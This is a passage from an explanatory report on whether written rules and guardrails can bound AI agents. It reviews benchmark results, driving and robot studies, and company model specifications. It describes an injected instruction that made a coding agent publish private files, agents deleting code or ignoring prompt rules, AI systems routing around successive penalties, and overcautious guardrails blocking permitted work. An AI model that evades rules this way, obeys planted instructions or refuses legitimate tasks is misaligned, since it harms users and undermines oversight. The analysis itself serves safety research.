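| GuardAgent on Mind2Web-SC (websites) | Researchers | The rules define which cases are unsafe | 69–94% | 0–14% of permitted tasks |

The 91% in the table excludes two types of risk for which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. Of the other 364 programs that the agent tried to run, the rules flagged 333. Most of the 31 they missed belonged to one type of risk, in which a program leaks secrets indirectly.

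Wang and colleagues report that o1's household rules had a recall (the share of unsafe tasks that were blocked) of 70.96% and a precision (the share of blocked tasks that were unsafe) of 95.56%. The two labels are probably swapped, because the paper also says the rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, which would be recall. There were 225 risky cases that o1 had not seen, and blocking 215 of them gives 95.56%. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, then 215 of the 303 blocked tasks were unsafe, which is 70.96%. If the labels are swapped, o1's rules missed few dangers but often stopped the robot from doing something harmless. If the labels are correct, the rules missed 29% of the dangers.

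### What the rule writers knew about the test

Most of the recall figures are far higher than the 55% to 71% of accident factors and hazards that engineers' methods identified in the Finnish studies, but they measure something different. An engineer who analyses a chemical plant has to work out what could go wrong, whereas for the first row of the table, Wang and colleagues wrote rules against dangers they had read about, such as an agent sending sensitive files to a website. Their result shows that people can express a known danger as a rule and that software can usually recognise it, but not how many dangers Wang and colleagues would have thought of themselves.

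The link between the rules and the test is even closer for ShieldAgent. Chen and colleagues took 960 tasks on six kinds of website and attacked the agent until it broke at least one of the rules that GPT-4o had extracted from policy documents. A case therefore could not be included because of a danger that GPT-4o overlooked or that the documents never mentioned. ShieldAgent was also right in 87% to 94% of cases on three benchmarks from other researchers, but Chen and colleagues first had to collect policies for those tasks.

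Xiang and colleagues wrote six rules for their website test. For example, users without a driving licence may not rent a car, and users under 18 may not book a hotel. A task counts as unsafe only if it breaks one of the six rules, so the test would treat booking the wrong hotel for an adult as an action to allow.

These scores are therefore closer to a measure of coverage within the rules' own scope than to a measure of validity, which has to be tested against real accidents. They are still useful, because a guardrail that misses violations of its own rules will not protect against other dangers either.

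Xiang and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a guardrail model trained to detect harmful content, such as text about violent crimes. It caught 2% of the forbidden website tasks and 3% of the forbidden requests for hospital records. A request to rent a car contains nothing violent or criminal, so a list of harmful content doesn't cover it.

The tests of o1's rules are more informative, because o1 had not seen 90% of the cases. But the unseen cases were of the same types as the examples, and the researchers had already told o1 which dangers to avoid. In a third test, on a self-driving car, o1 received no examples, only the traffic laws the car had to obey. Its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Hand-written rules from an earlier project prevented violations in all eight, but they were designed for these same scenarios. The hand-written rules did better than o1's in all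 three domains, and some of that advantage must come from their writers' knowledge of the test cases.

### Accidents that break no traffic rule

One study, *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), did count failures outside the rules. It tested guardrails for DriveLM, a language model that makes driving decisions, on situations that had led to accidents. GPT-4o judged whether each decision would have caused an accident. The researchers then sorted the failures by cause, with a separate category for any that involved breaking a traffic rule, such as running a red light.

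| Guardrail | Failures that broke a traffic rule | Failures that broke none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,395 | 5,018 | 6,413 |
| SafeAuto | 617 | 4,997 | 5,614 |
| GuardAD | 369 | 3,191 | 3,560 |

When no guardrail was used, 78% of the failures happened without breaking an explicit traffic rule, so perfectly enforcing the traffic code would have prevented at most 22% of them.

SafeAuto, an earlier guardrail, is close to such an enforcer because it corrects the model's decisions using a fixed set of traffic rules. It more than halved the failures that broke a rule and left the number of other failures almost unchanged. It may have helped a little more than the totals show, because a car that no longer runs a red light can still hit a cyclist, which moves the failure from the first column to the second.

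GuardAD also uses written rules, but they go beyond the traffic code and cover the positions and movements of other road users. For example, the car must slow down or stop if a cyclist is approaching from the front. The guardrail also takes the previous four steps into account. Failures caused by someone suddenly appearing or changing direction fell from 1,316 to 451 under GuardAD, compared with 1,178 under SafeAuto. Zhang and colleagues found many of the missing rules by asking how traffic situations develop rather than which laws a driver could break, so the high number of accidents outside the traffic code is not an argument against rules as such.

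More rules would not prevent all of the 3,191 remaining failures. More than half are in a mixed category that includes misread instructions and unrecognised objects, and a rule about cyclists cannot help if the guardrail doesn't detect the cyclist. In another 1,055 failures, the car made an unsafe decision although it broke no rule and nobody had moved unexpectedly. GuardAD reduced this group by only 19%, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not fully capture such errors.

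When the researchers made the car brake or stop after every detected violation, instead of asking the model for a better decision, the accident rate fell from 36% to 29%, but the driving-task score dropped below that of the model without any guardrail. The researchers also ran 20 trials with an experienced driver in a vehicle connected to a simulator, in which a pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane. The driver hit the pedestrian in 35% of trials, DriveLM alone in 65%, and DriveLM with GuardAD in 40%. With so few trials, the driver and GuardAD differed by only one collision. Some of these accidents may be unavoidable by the time anyone can react.

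The study measured a car's decisions in situations already known to be dangerous, so its 78% does not apply to office agents. But the developer of an email agent starts with fewer rules than DriveLM's did, because email has no equivalent of the traffic code, which legislators have revised for over a century in response to accidents.

### Vague, narrow and conflicting rules

A rule can address the right danger and still fail because of how it is written. One guideline that Wang and colleagues gave o1 was not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results. The model turned this into a ban on pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. For the self-driving car, o1 wrote a rule that stops the vehicle suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusts the following, yielding and overtaking distances.

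Other rules from o1 were too narrow. Its rule to protect important configuration files recognised only the files and folders in its examples. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove let the robot heat a kettle full of wine. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Each rule addressed a known danger but covered only part of it, as did the calendar agent's rule for `send_email`.

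The hand-written rule about pouring avoids both problems. It lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. This one rule covers 96 of the benchmark's risky cases. The researchers did not have to think of laptops, because whatever is missing from the list is protected. However, the robot cannot water a plant that they forgot to include. This drawback was small in the benchmark, where all the rules together reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed by only about four percentage points. A real kitchen has more kinds of objects, so the list would have to be longer or the robot would refuse more often.

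Models also have trouble applying vague rules. GuardAgent did well on most of the six website rules, but with GPT-4 it often missed violations of the one that restricts searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries. Xiang and colleagues explain that this rule covers a wider range of situations than the others, and that the detail in requests kept the model from recognizing that the rule applied.

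Google DeepMind has tried to solve the problem for robots by generating large numbers of rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of these rules a constitution, which a model reads as ordinary text before deciding whether an instruction is acceptable. The constitution is meant to cover common-sense dangers that the paper describes as hard to list exhaustively, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls such constraints "innumerable".

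To write the rules, the researchers start with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the unsafe ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program keeps only the rules that add something new and do not conflict with the rest.

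The team tested the constitutions on its own ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often answers about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation match people's judgements. With the best generated constitution, the answers matched in 84.3% of cases. That was better than with no constitution or with the human-written ones, which include Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

The test is fairer than most in the table above because the researchers kept the images, situations and rules used to write constitutions out of it. Rules generated from the photographs also improved results on another part of the benchmark, based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, so the rules were not fitted to just one kind of scene.

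But Gemini also wrote most of the test situations, including those based on hospital injury reports. A danger that Gemini overlooks is likely to be missing from both the constitution and the test, just as two hospital teams with similar experience can overlook the same failure. The injury reports reduce this problem because they describe real injuries. The 84.3% also combines missed dangers with false alarms, and some of the disagreement may be between people, who do not all find the same behaviour undesirable.

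Sermanet and colleagues consider it inevitable that constitutions have corner cases in which the text does not define the intended behaviour or leads to unintended behaviour. For example, a robot that strictly follows Asimov's first law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human. Refusing also breaks the law, which forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot runs in circles because one law requires it to obey an order that sends it towards a danger, and another requires it to avoid that danger.

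A model automated the search for such cases. It invented a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amended the rule to handle it, and repeated this until it found no further problem. For one generated constitution, the amendments raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. Because only the text changed, this gain suggests that much of the original disagreement came from how the rules were written. After about ten rounds, however, the rules tended to be long and very general. Asimov's first law, for example, gained an exception for minimising harm, which resolves the surgery case but leaves the robot to judge which option is less harmful. The model may also stop finding problems while some corner cases remain.

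### Rules that exist but are not enforced

Even a complete and precise rule has no effect if nothing makes the agent follow it. Xiang and colleagues tested this by putting their rules in the agent's own instructions instead of having GuardAgent check its actions. With the six website rules, the agent refused 5% to 58% of forbidden tasks, depending on the underlying model, while GuardAgent caught 69% to 94% with the same rules and models. For hospital records, the agent refused 77% to 91% of forbidden requests and GuardAgent caught 97% to 98%.

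Adding the access rules to the agent's instructions also interfered with its work. The researchers had chosen hospital questions that the agent could answer correctly with GPT-4. With the rules added, it both allowed and correctly answered only 3% of the permitted questions.

A separate checker can fail in a similar way if it relies on a model to interpret the rules. In one case, a nurse's question required the hospital's diagnosis database, which nurses may not use. A model that checked the request without writing code added the database to the nurse's list of permissions and approved the request. GuardAgent avoided this mistake because its code compared the request with the original list.

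Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of enforcing the same policies. When they gave GPT-4o all the policies at once and asked which rules the agent had broken, it named 32% of them. Asking about each rule separately raised this to 72%, but also led GPT-4o to flag about 17% of safe cases. ShieldAgent found 90% with far fewer false alarms. Because GPT-4o missed violations of rules it had been given, a developer who saw only the 32% might wrongly conclude that the policies were incomplete.

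High recall on recorded cases does not guarantee safe behaviour in use. Chen and colleagues connected ShieldAgent to a working web agent, where it checked each step and gave the agent feedback. On average across six kinds of website, the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 45% to 64%, so more than a third still broke a policy. One likely reason is that the agent had to understand the feedback and change its behaviour, whereas a guardrail that blocks actions works whether or not the agent responds to feedback.

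Robots have the same difficulty with explicit limits. The second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also describes, includes limits specific to a robot's body, such as how much force it may use or how far it may reach. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, also lists following such constraints as an open gap, although training a model to reason about safety improved its results.

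These models date from 2025, and Xiang and colleagues used older ones. Today's models probably follow written rules much more reliably, so the enforcement figures are likely out of date. However, following rules more reliably doesn't prevent dangers that the rules don't mention.

### What went wrong in real incidents

After an incident, a developer needs to know whether a rule was missing, too vague or not enforced, because each problem has a different fix. Doshi and colleagues describe a GitHub leak in which an attacker's instructions made a coding agent publish private files. Any of these three problems could have allowed it.

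If the developer had rules against deleting code and running unknown programs, but none about moving data from a private project to a public one, the fix is to add a rule about reading private data and then publishing it.

If a rule had told the agent not to disclose sensitive information, a guardrail could not have applied it without knowing which data were sensitive and who could read the place where the agent was about to publish them. The labels that Doshi and colleagues propose would supply this information, which adding more rules like this one would not have done.

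Finally, the agent's instructions may have forbidden this exact transfer, with no other software checking that it obeyed. The model would then have received both the developer's rule and the attacker's text, and could have followed either. In the experiment with the website rules, agents often ignored their instructions even though nobody was attacking them. The fix in that case is to move the rule out of the prompt and into a check that runs before the tool does.

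Doshi and colleagues do not say which rules the agent had. They consider such leaks difficult to foresee, which is most consistent with a missing rule. But the same leak would have happened if there had been a rule that only the agent itself was supposed to follow.

In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches. A rule that agents may delete only what the user asked them to delete would not have stopped it, because the agent's error was about what the user had asked for. To catch such an error, something other than the agent has to read the instruction, as the second model in auto mode does.

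A rule against the other mistake, migrating a live production database, is easy to think of and state. But to enforce it, the guardrail must be able to identify which databases are in production. If an engineer connects a new production database without labelling it, the rule will not apply to it.

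## Does the evidence show that rule lists cannot bound an AI agent?

The evidence on hazard lists suggests a short argument against relying on written rules:

1. Lists that people derive by hand omit a sizeable share of the hazards.
2. Rules derived from such a list have the same omissions.
3. The agent will sooner or later take some of the omitted actions.
4. The guardrail permits whatever its rules do not name.

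The rules bound the agent if and only if the guardrail blocks every action the agent will ever attempt that is harmful in its context. If all four premises are true, the agent will at some point do something harmful that no rule stops, so the list alone does not bound it.

Bounding an agent is a demanding standard. Rules that fall short of it can still be useful, just as a door lock is worth having even if some burglars can pick it. The argument can show at most that a developer who has written rules cannot assume that everything else the agent does is safe. Each premise also holds for only some agents and guardrails.

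### How much the omissions matter

In the small tests described earlier, hazard analyses covered 55% to 71% of what went wrong in plants and hospitals. These figures give every hazard or contributing factor the same weight. Suppose a system has ten hazards and the analyst lists six, or 60% of them. If each of the six causes an expected loss of $100 a year and each of the missing four causes $5, the list covers 97% of the expected loss. If the amounts are swapped, it covers 7%.

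Most of the failures that each London hospital team ranked highest were missing from the other team's list, which gives little support to the idea that analysts mostly overlook minor things. The Process Improvement Institute's figures for major scenarios are more encouraging, but they come without the underlying data.

Software agents also differ from hospitals and chemical plants in ways that make them easier to test and correct. A developer can run an agent thousands of times in a copy of the real system with fake email accounts, which nobody can do with a refinery. Software can log every tool call, whereas hospital staff leave most errors unreported, and a new rule can reach every copy of an agent on the same day. Other differences make agents harder to analyse. The older methods worked best on physical equipment, which the calendar agent doesn't have, and agents, unlike refineries, can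 take written instructions from strangers.

The hospital and plant figures therefore can't serve as estimates for agents. But one serious omission is enough to support the argument if the agent reaches it, and Anthropic expects its own list of dangerous permissions to be incomplete.

### Why contracts leave gaps

Research on contracts gives another reason to expect omissions, one that does not depend on hospitals or refineries. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying what an AI system should do with writing a contract. A complete contract would state the consequences of every action in every possible situation, and economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" does not cover a hurricane that destroys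 the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons for such gaps from the economic literature. Most of them apply to the calendar agent too.

| Reason for the gap | What it could look like in the calendar agent's rules |
|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of the situation | No rule mentions an interpreter who isn't on the invitation |
| Working out and writing the term costs too much | The developer thinks of events that cross time zones but considers them too rare to deserve a rule |
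| Enforcing the term costs too much | A ban on tactless emails would need a person to read each one |
| Nobody can observe or verify the situation | Whether a title is private depends on what Bob already knows |
| The parties plan to revise the contract | The developer starts with a short list and adds rules after incidents |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gap | The guardrail asks the user |

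In a hazard study, only an interpreter nobody thought of would count as an omission. The other gaps can remain in the rules even if the analyst listed the hazard, so a set of rules may cover less than the list it is based on. Some of these gaps are also sensible, because a developer who expects to learn a lot from the first month of use may do better to wait than to guess.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, not about guardrails. Their reasoning also applies to guardrails because it mostly concerns the limits of the people who write such specifications. But the theory does not predict how much a given list will omit.

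### One rule for hazards nobody listed

Rules don't necessarily have the same omissions as the list they are based on. Suppose the calendar agent has 20 hazards and the analyst lists 12. Of the 20, 9 are ways for private data to reach an outsider, and the analyst listed 4 of those. If the developer writes a narrow rule for each listed hazard, the rules block 12 hazards and miss 8. If the developer instead replaces the 4 private-data rules with one that blocks any transfer of private data to outsiders, the rules also cover the 5 the analyst left out and miss only 3.

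Now suppose the developer replaces the four narrow disclosure rules with one broad rule that bars sending private data to outside recipients. This rule blocks all nine disclosures, including the five that nobody listed. Together with the other eight rules, it covers 17 of the 20 hazards, so the share missed falls from 40% to 15%.

The five unlisted disclosures could differ widely. An event title might reveal a job interview, a guest list might reveal a planned merger, or an attacker's message might tell the agent to send the whole calendar to an unknown address. The analyst doesn't have to imagine any of these, because they all end with private data entering a tool that sends it to someone who should not have it. The guardrail checks for that step, regardless of what led to it.

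Doshi and colleagues build their first specification on this principle. Their proposed labels can also be "unsure", in which case the guardrail asks the user. Because the rule depends on accurate labels, they suggest accepting tools from an open market only if the vendor is trusted or someone has certified the labels.

A rule about private data would not prevent a double booking or the interpreter's wasted trip. It also may not stop every disclosure. If the agent clears the user's calendar at noon every Tuesday, Bob may infer that the user is seeing a therapist, even though no email contains private data. The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as the one about the budget review.

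Broad rules can therefore cover unlisted examples of a harm, but only if someone has already recognised that kind of harm. A rule as vague as "do not cause harm" would cover all 20 hazards, but no program could check whether an agent followed it.

### Whether the agent reaches the gaps

An unsafe action missing from the list does no harm if the agent can't take it. The calendar agent has only three tools, and if its emails are limited to approved templates, it has few ways to cause trouble. Security engineers call the general principle of giving a program only the access it needs "least privilege."

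Omissions from a list can cause more harm as agents handle more tasks. If an unsafe action missing from the list causes harm once in 10,000 tasks, it would do so about 1,000 times a year at a company whose agents handle ten million tasks a year.

Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success and may be able to tailor attacks to a particular defence. For example, someone who can send the agent calendar invitations can try different wordings until one gets past the guardrail.

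The agent's search for a solution may also lead it to gaps in the list. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on AI alignment, describes an AI system that looks for the best way to reach a goal. Its programmers dislike the plan it finds, X, and add a penalty meant to exclude it. The system then chooses the next-best plan, which is often very similar to X but just different enough to avoid the penalty.

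In the essay's example, the goal is human happiness. As the system becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise this, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts to design a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers paying people to do so. Each penalty works but does not remove the reason the plan scored well.

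According to Arbital, the problem is foreseeable when three conditions hold. First, the system searches for ways to reach its goal, so blocking one option leads it to another. Second, there are so many similar options that nobody can be sure of having described them all. Third, the programmers can't give the system an exact definition of what they value. A programmer who forbids the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square amounts to the same move, but nobody can check every email an agent might write.

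A guardrail that makes the agent revise a blocked plan helps create the first condition, because the agent tries again with the same goal. Suppose the calendar agent has found that people accept a new time more readily if they know the reason. If a rule keeps the medical appointment out of its emails, the agent might mention the appointment in the meeting's description, or ask Carla to explain it to Bob. It could do this without intending to evade the rule, because these are the best remaining ways to get the meeting moved.

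Training could make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics about jobs that an employer can only partly measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones, because it can count repairs but not honest diagnoses. A developer who rewards an agent for finished tasks and penalises it only for breaking listed rules may likewise reward harmful shortcuts that no rule mentions.

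Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for designing fleets in a naval wargame, is an old example of a program getting round successive rules. In Lenat's account, quoted in a comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the rules required players to hold back some of their ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that the exchange took time. Lenat says the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

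A wargame with a clear winner suits this kind of search unusually well, and Eurisko looked only for winning fleets. Whether the argument applies to current agents depends on how much they resemble Eurisko. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on the Arbital essay that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties. He thought that if nobody can define a goal explicitly, the system should not maximise an explicit definition of it. The essay's author suspected that the alternative Christiano had in mind, a system guided by people's approval, would also end up maximising something.

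Another reply is that the system could learn the general rule behind the specific ones. In *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. After several such bans, the robot should be able to infer that it must not break any vases. One commenter warns that the simplest rule that fits the examples is not always the intended one. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the button is what matters.

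When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from examples, its rule on configuration files was too narrow and its rule on pouring was too broad. Current models probably generalise better, but a developer would have to test that.

Agents do take actions that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 with examples from the company's evaluations and internal use of Claude. But an unintended action does not necessarily get around a rule, as the deleted code branches showed.

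### What happens to an action no rule mentions

When a guardrail's rules don't cover an action, the developer can have it refuse, ask a person or consult another model instead of permitting the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the equivalent decision in economics, where someone must have the authority to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Economic theory suggests giving that authority to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the outcome. For an agent, the guardrail's default determines who has that authority.

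| Default | Who decides | Main cost | Evidence from the earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent | Unlisted hazards go ahead | 78% of a driving model's failures broke no traffic rule |
| Deny | Whoever wrote the list of permissions | Useful work stops | Rules that included an allowlist for pouring cut a household robot's completed safe tasks from 59% to 54% |
| Ask a person | The user | Interruptions and inattention | Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts |
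| Refer to a model | A second model | Missed dangers and false alarms | ShieldAgent found 90% of broken rules and flagged 4.8% of safe cases |

Computer security has favoured denying access by default for decades. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is that a system should grant access only where someone has identified a reason for it. In any large system, people will fail to consider some things properly, and they notice mistakes in an allowlist sooner than mistakes in a blocklist. If someone leaves a needed permission off an allowlist, the agent refuses a legitimate request and the user complains, whereas a danger missing from a blocklist can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

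An allowlist blocks hazardous actions that its developer didn't think of, but only if they fall outside what it permits. The calendar agent has to send emails, so a list that permits `send_email` also lets the agent disclose the medical appointment. To prevent this, the developer has to permit emails only in certain contexts, and somebody has to think of those contexts. An allowlist can therefore miss the same hazards as a blocklist if its entries are too broad.

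If the entries on a list of permitted actions are too narrow, the agent becomes hard to use. Suppose the list permits 95% of the harmless calls an agent needs to make, and each task takes ten calls. If the gaps are spread evenly, only about 60% of tasks finish without a block (0.95¹⁰). The household robot's performance fell much less in its more limited test.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. If an agent has already moved a noon meeting and the guardrail blocks the email telling Bob about the change, he will still arrive at noon. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at high speed. If the guardrail rejects the model's steering command and does nothing else, the car crashes.

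Asking a person to approve actions works only if the person pays attention. Doshi and colleagues cite research showing that too many notifications lead to habituation and security fatigue. The 93% acceptance rate does not prove this by itself, because most of the requests may have been harmless, and a careful user would accept nearly all of those. Anthropic's observation that users stop reading the prompts is stronger evidence.

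Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the capacity to make it. A user who approves requests without reading them has only formal authority. In practice the agent decides, as it would if the default were to allow everything, but the user shares the blame.

A second model can read every request, but it makes mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the second model has ShieldAgent's error rates. It would catch nine of the dangerous actions, miss one, and flag about 480 safe ones. Blocking every flagged action would stop about 53 safe actions for each dangerous one. If the flagged actions went to the user for approval instead, the user would review about 490 requests rather than 10,000, but would never see the dangerous action the model missed.

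Models can also be far worse judges than this. Pandya and colleagues asked several to judge steering commands in a simulated driving task without training them for it. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, recognised 92% of the unsafe commands but only 2% of the safe ones, so as a guardrail it would have blocked almost everything. Llama 3.1 70B recognised 95% of the safe commands but only 5% of the unsafe ones, so it would have allowed almost everything. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and steering by text description is an unusual task, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge emails. They still show why a developer should measure both kinds of error.

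Developers can also use different defaults for different actions. The four tiers of Doshi and colleagues allow this, so that users see a prompt only when a decision could lead to a real loss. The calendar agent could read events freely but would need approval to email an address it has never used. The premise that the guardrail permits what it does not name is therefore true of a pure blocklist but not of every set of written rules. Arbital argues against blocklists but recommends that AI systems work within conservative categories of approved strategies, which is a form of allowlist.

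### Limits on outcomes

All these defaults apply to actions. Another approach is to define states of the world that must not occur and block any action that would make one unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail of this kind, called ReGuard, in October 2025. It uses ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering for keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits.

The developer starts by writing a margin function, ℓ(*s*), which measures how far a state *s* is from failure. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, it is 50 minus the total in the cart. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. A negative margin means failure. The value of a state is then

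V(*s*) = the largest value, over all possible ways of acting from now on, of the smallest margin that ever occurs

If V(*s*) is negative, failure is inevitable. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the value that would follow it. If that value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest value, so it always has an alternative to stopping.

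The shopping test shows why looking ahead matters. The agent could remove at most five items before checkout, and only the final total counted. Suppose the cart contains $110 worth of goods and the five most expensive items cost $65 together. Removing those five leaves $45, which is within the budget. If the agent first adds an $8 item, the lowest total it can reach is $53, which is over the budget. A rule against expensive purchases would not have stopped it from adding that item.

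Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by having a small language model act in simulations and learn from the outcomes. In the driving task, the model received a text description of the road and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight.

| Who steered | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail with full access to the simulation | 85% | 13% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
| The same kind of small model, trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44% | 56% |
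| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 40% | 59% |

One of the two small models learned from what happened to the car, and the other from a language model's assessment of whether each action was safe. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. When the monitor stopped the simulation as soon as it predicted a failure, the failure rate was the lowest of all, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. When it instead handed control to a recovery model, it often did so too late to help.

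In the shopping test, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was built on. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, and eight carts are too few to tell these systems apart.

The premise that analysts omit hazards applies only partly to this approach, because the developer has to list bad outcomes but not all the actions that lead to them. One formula, for example, covers the many ways to overspend. The developer still has to think of each outcome. If nobody thinks of the interpreter, no margin function includes the wasted trip. The state also has to be measurable, and while a program can add up a cart, it can't measure how close Bob is to guessing a diagnosis.

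ReGuard also lacks the guarantee that the mathematics seems to provide, because it only learns an estimate of V. It approved 44% of the steering commands after which its own recovery strategy failed to save the car. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many kinds of agent lack, and that each guardrail works only for the definition of failure it was trained on.

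An outcome-based guardrail also optimizes for a goal, so a poor definition of failure can mislead it too. Under the $50 formula, for example, the safest cart is an empty one. ReGuard limits this problem by intervening only when it predicts a failure. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver who followed only urgent warnings, and it learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. This helped the driver avoid obstacles, but few people would want a shopping assistant to use the same technique.

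### What explicit rules do better

Even if most of these criticisms are right, there are still good reasons to prefer explicit rules. A rule in code returns the same result for the same call. A developer can test it before release, tell customers exactly what it blocks, and run it on last month's log to see which legitimate actions it would have stopped. A model that judges each case may give different answers to two similar requests, and its explanations may not reflect how it reached them.

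Rules also make audits easier. After a leak, an investigator can check whether a rule applied to the call, whether the data had the right label, and who approved any exception. If a model simply judged the email acceptable, the investigator learns much less about what to fix.

Persuasive text also has no effect on code that compares two labels. An attacker can write that the company's lawyers have approved the transfer, or that a patient will die unless the agent sends the file. A model that reads this text might act on it, but the code doesn't use the text in its comparison. The attacker can still target the exceptions, for example by persuading the user to authorise the email, and a predictable rule is a fixed target to probe. But an exception that needs the user's approval is much easier to defend than a model that anyone can try to persuade by email.

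Doshi and colleagues want guarantees for customer data and medical records because even an unlikely leak may be unacceptable. A rule that keeps labelled records out of every external tool does bound what the agent can do with those records, if the labels are correct and every call is checked. The argument that rule lists omit some unsafe actions counts only against the broader claim that an agent that obeys all its rules is safe in general.

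### Rules and judgement in AI companies' specifications

AI companies face the same choice between rules and judgement when they write down how their models should behave. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the case for judgement with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around the vase. Law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and the worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

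They argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to fill gaps from the norms of the society around them. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, for example, nobody will mind a broken vase. They think nobody could write all these norms into the system, just as nobody could write a complete contract. This was a research proposal in 2018. Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from human writing, and two leading companies now rely on that knowledge.

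Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority for its other guidance. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the January 2026 version as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Anthropic compares this approach with trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement rather than follow rigid checklists.

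In its announcement, Anthropic grants that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but warns that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, such as helping someone to make biological weapons. This is one response to the problem that counts of hazards do not measure severity. A short list of catastrophic actions can be useful even if it omits nearly every minor hazard, because it is not meant to cover them.

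According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, many parts of Claude's constitution state broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, but the document also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples of decisions. These details help outsiders judge whether a model has acted as intended, although outsiders can't predict its answer as exactly as they could with a rule in code.

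OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The version of October 29, 2026, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version drops most of the detailed rules on style. It also adds a section on human oversight, under which models must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

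Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm still means respecting firm safety boundaries, as well as considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Under a "chain of command", OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within what remains. OpenAI's reason for this arrangement is that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

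Judgement can cover hazards that no list contains. A model that understands why medical appointments are private does not need a rule about meeting descriptions. But judgement is hard to specify for difficult cases, where people most want to know what the model will do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because the considerations in each one support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what to do when considerations conflict. The calendar agent faces a small conflict of this kind if Bob asks why the user keeps cancelling, because honesty, care for Bob and the user's privacy favour different replies.

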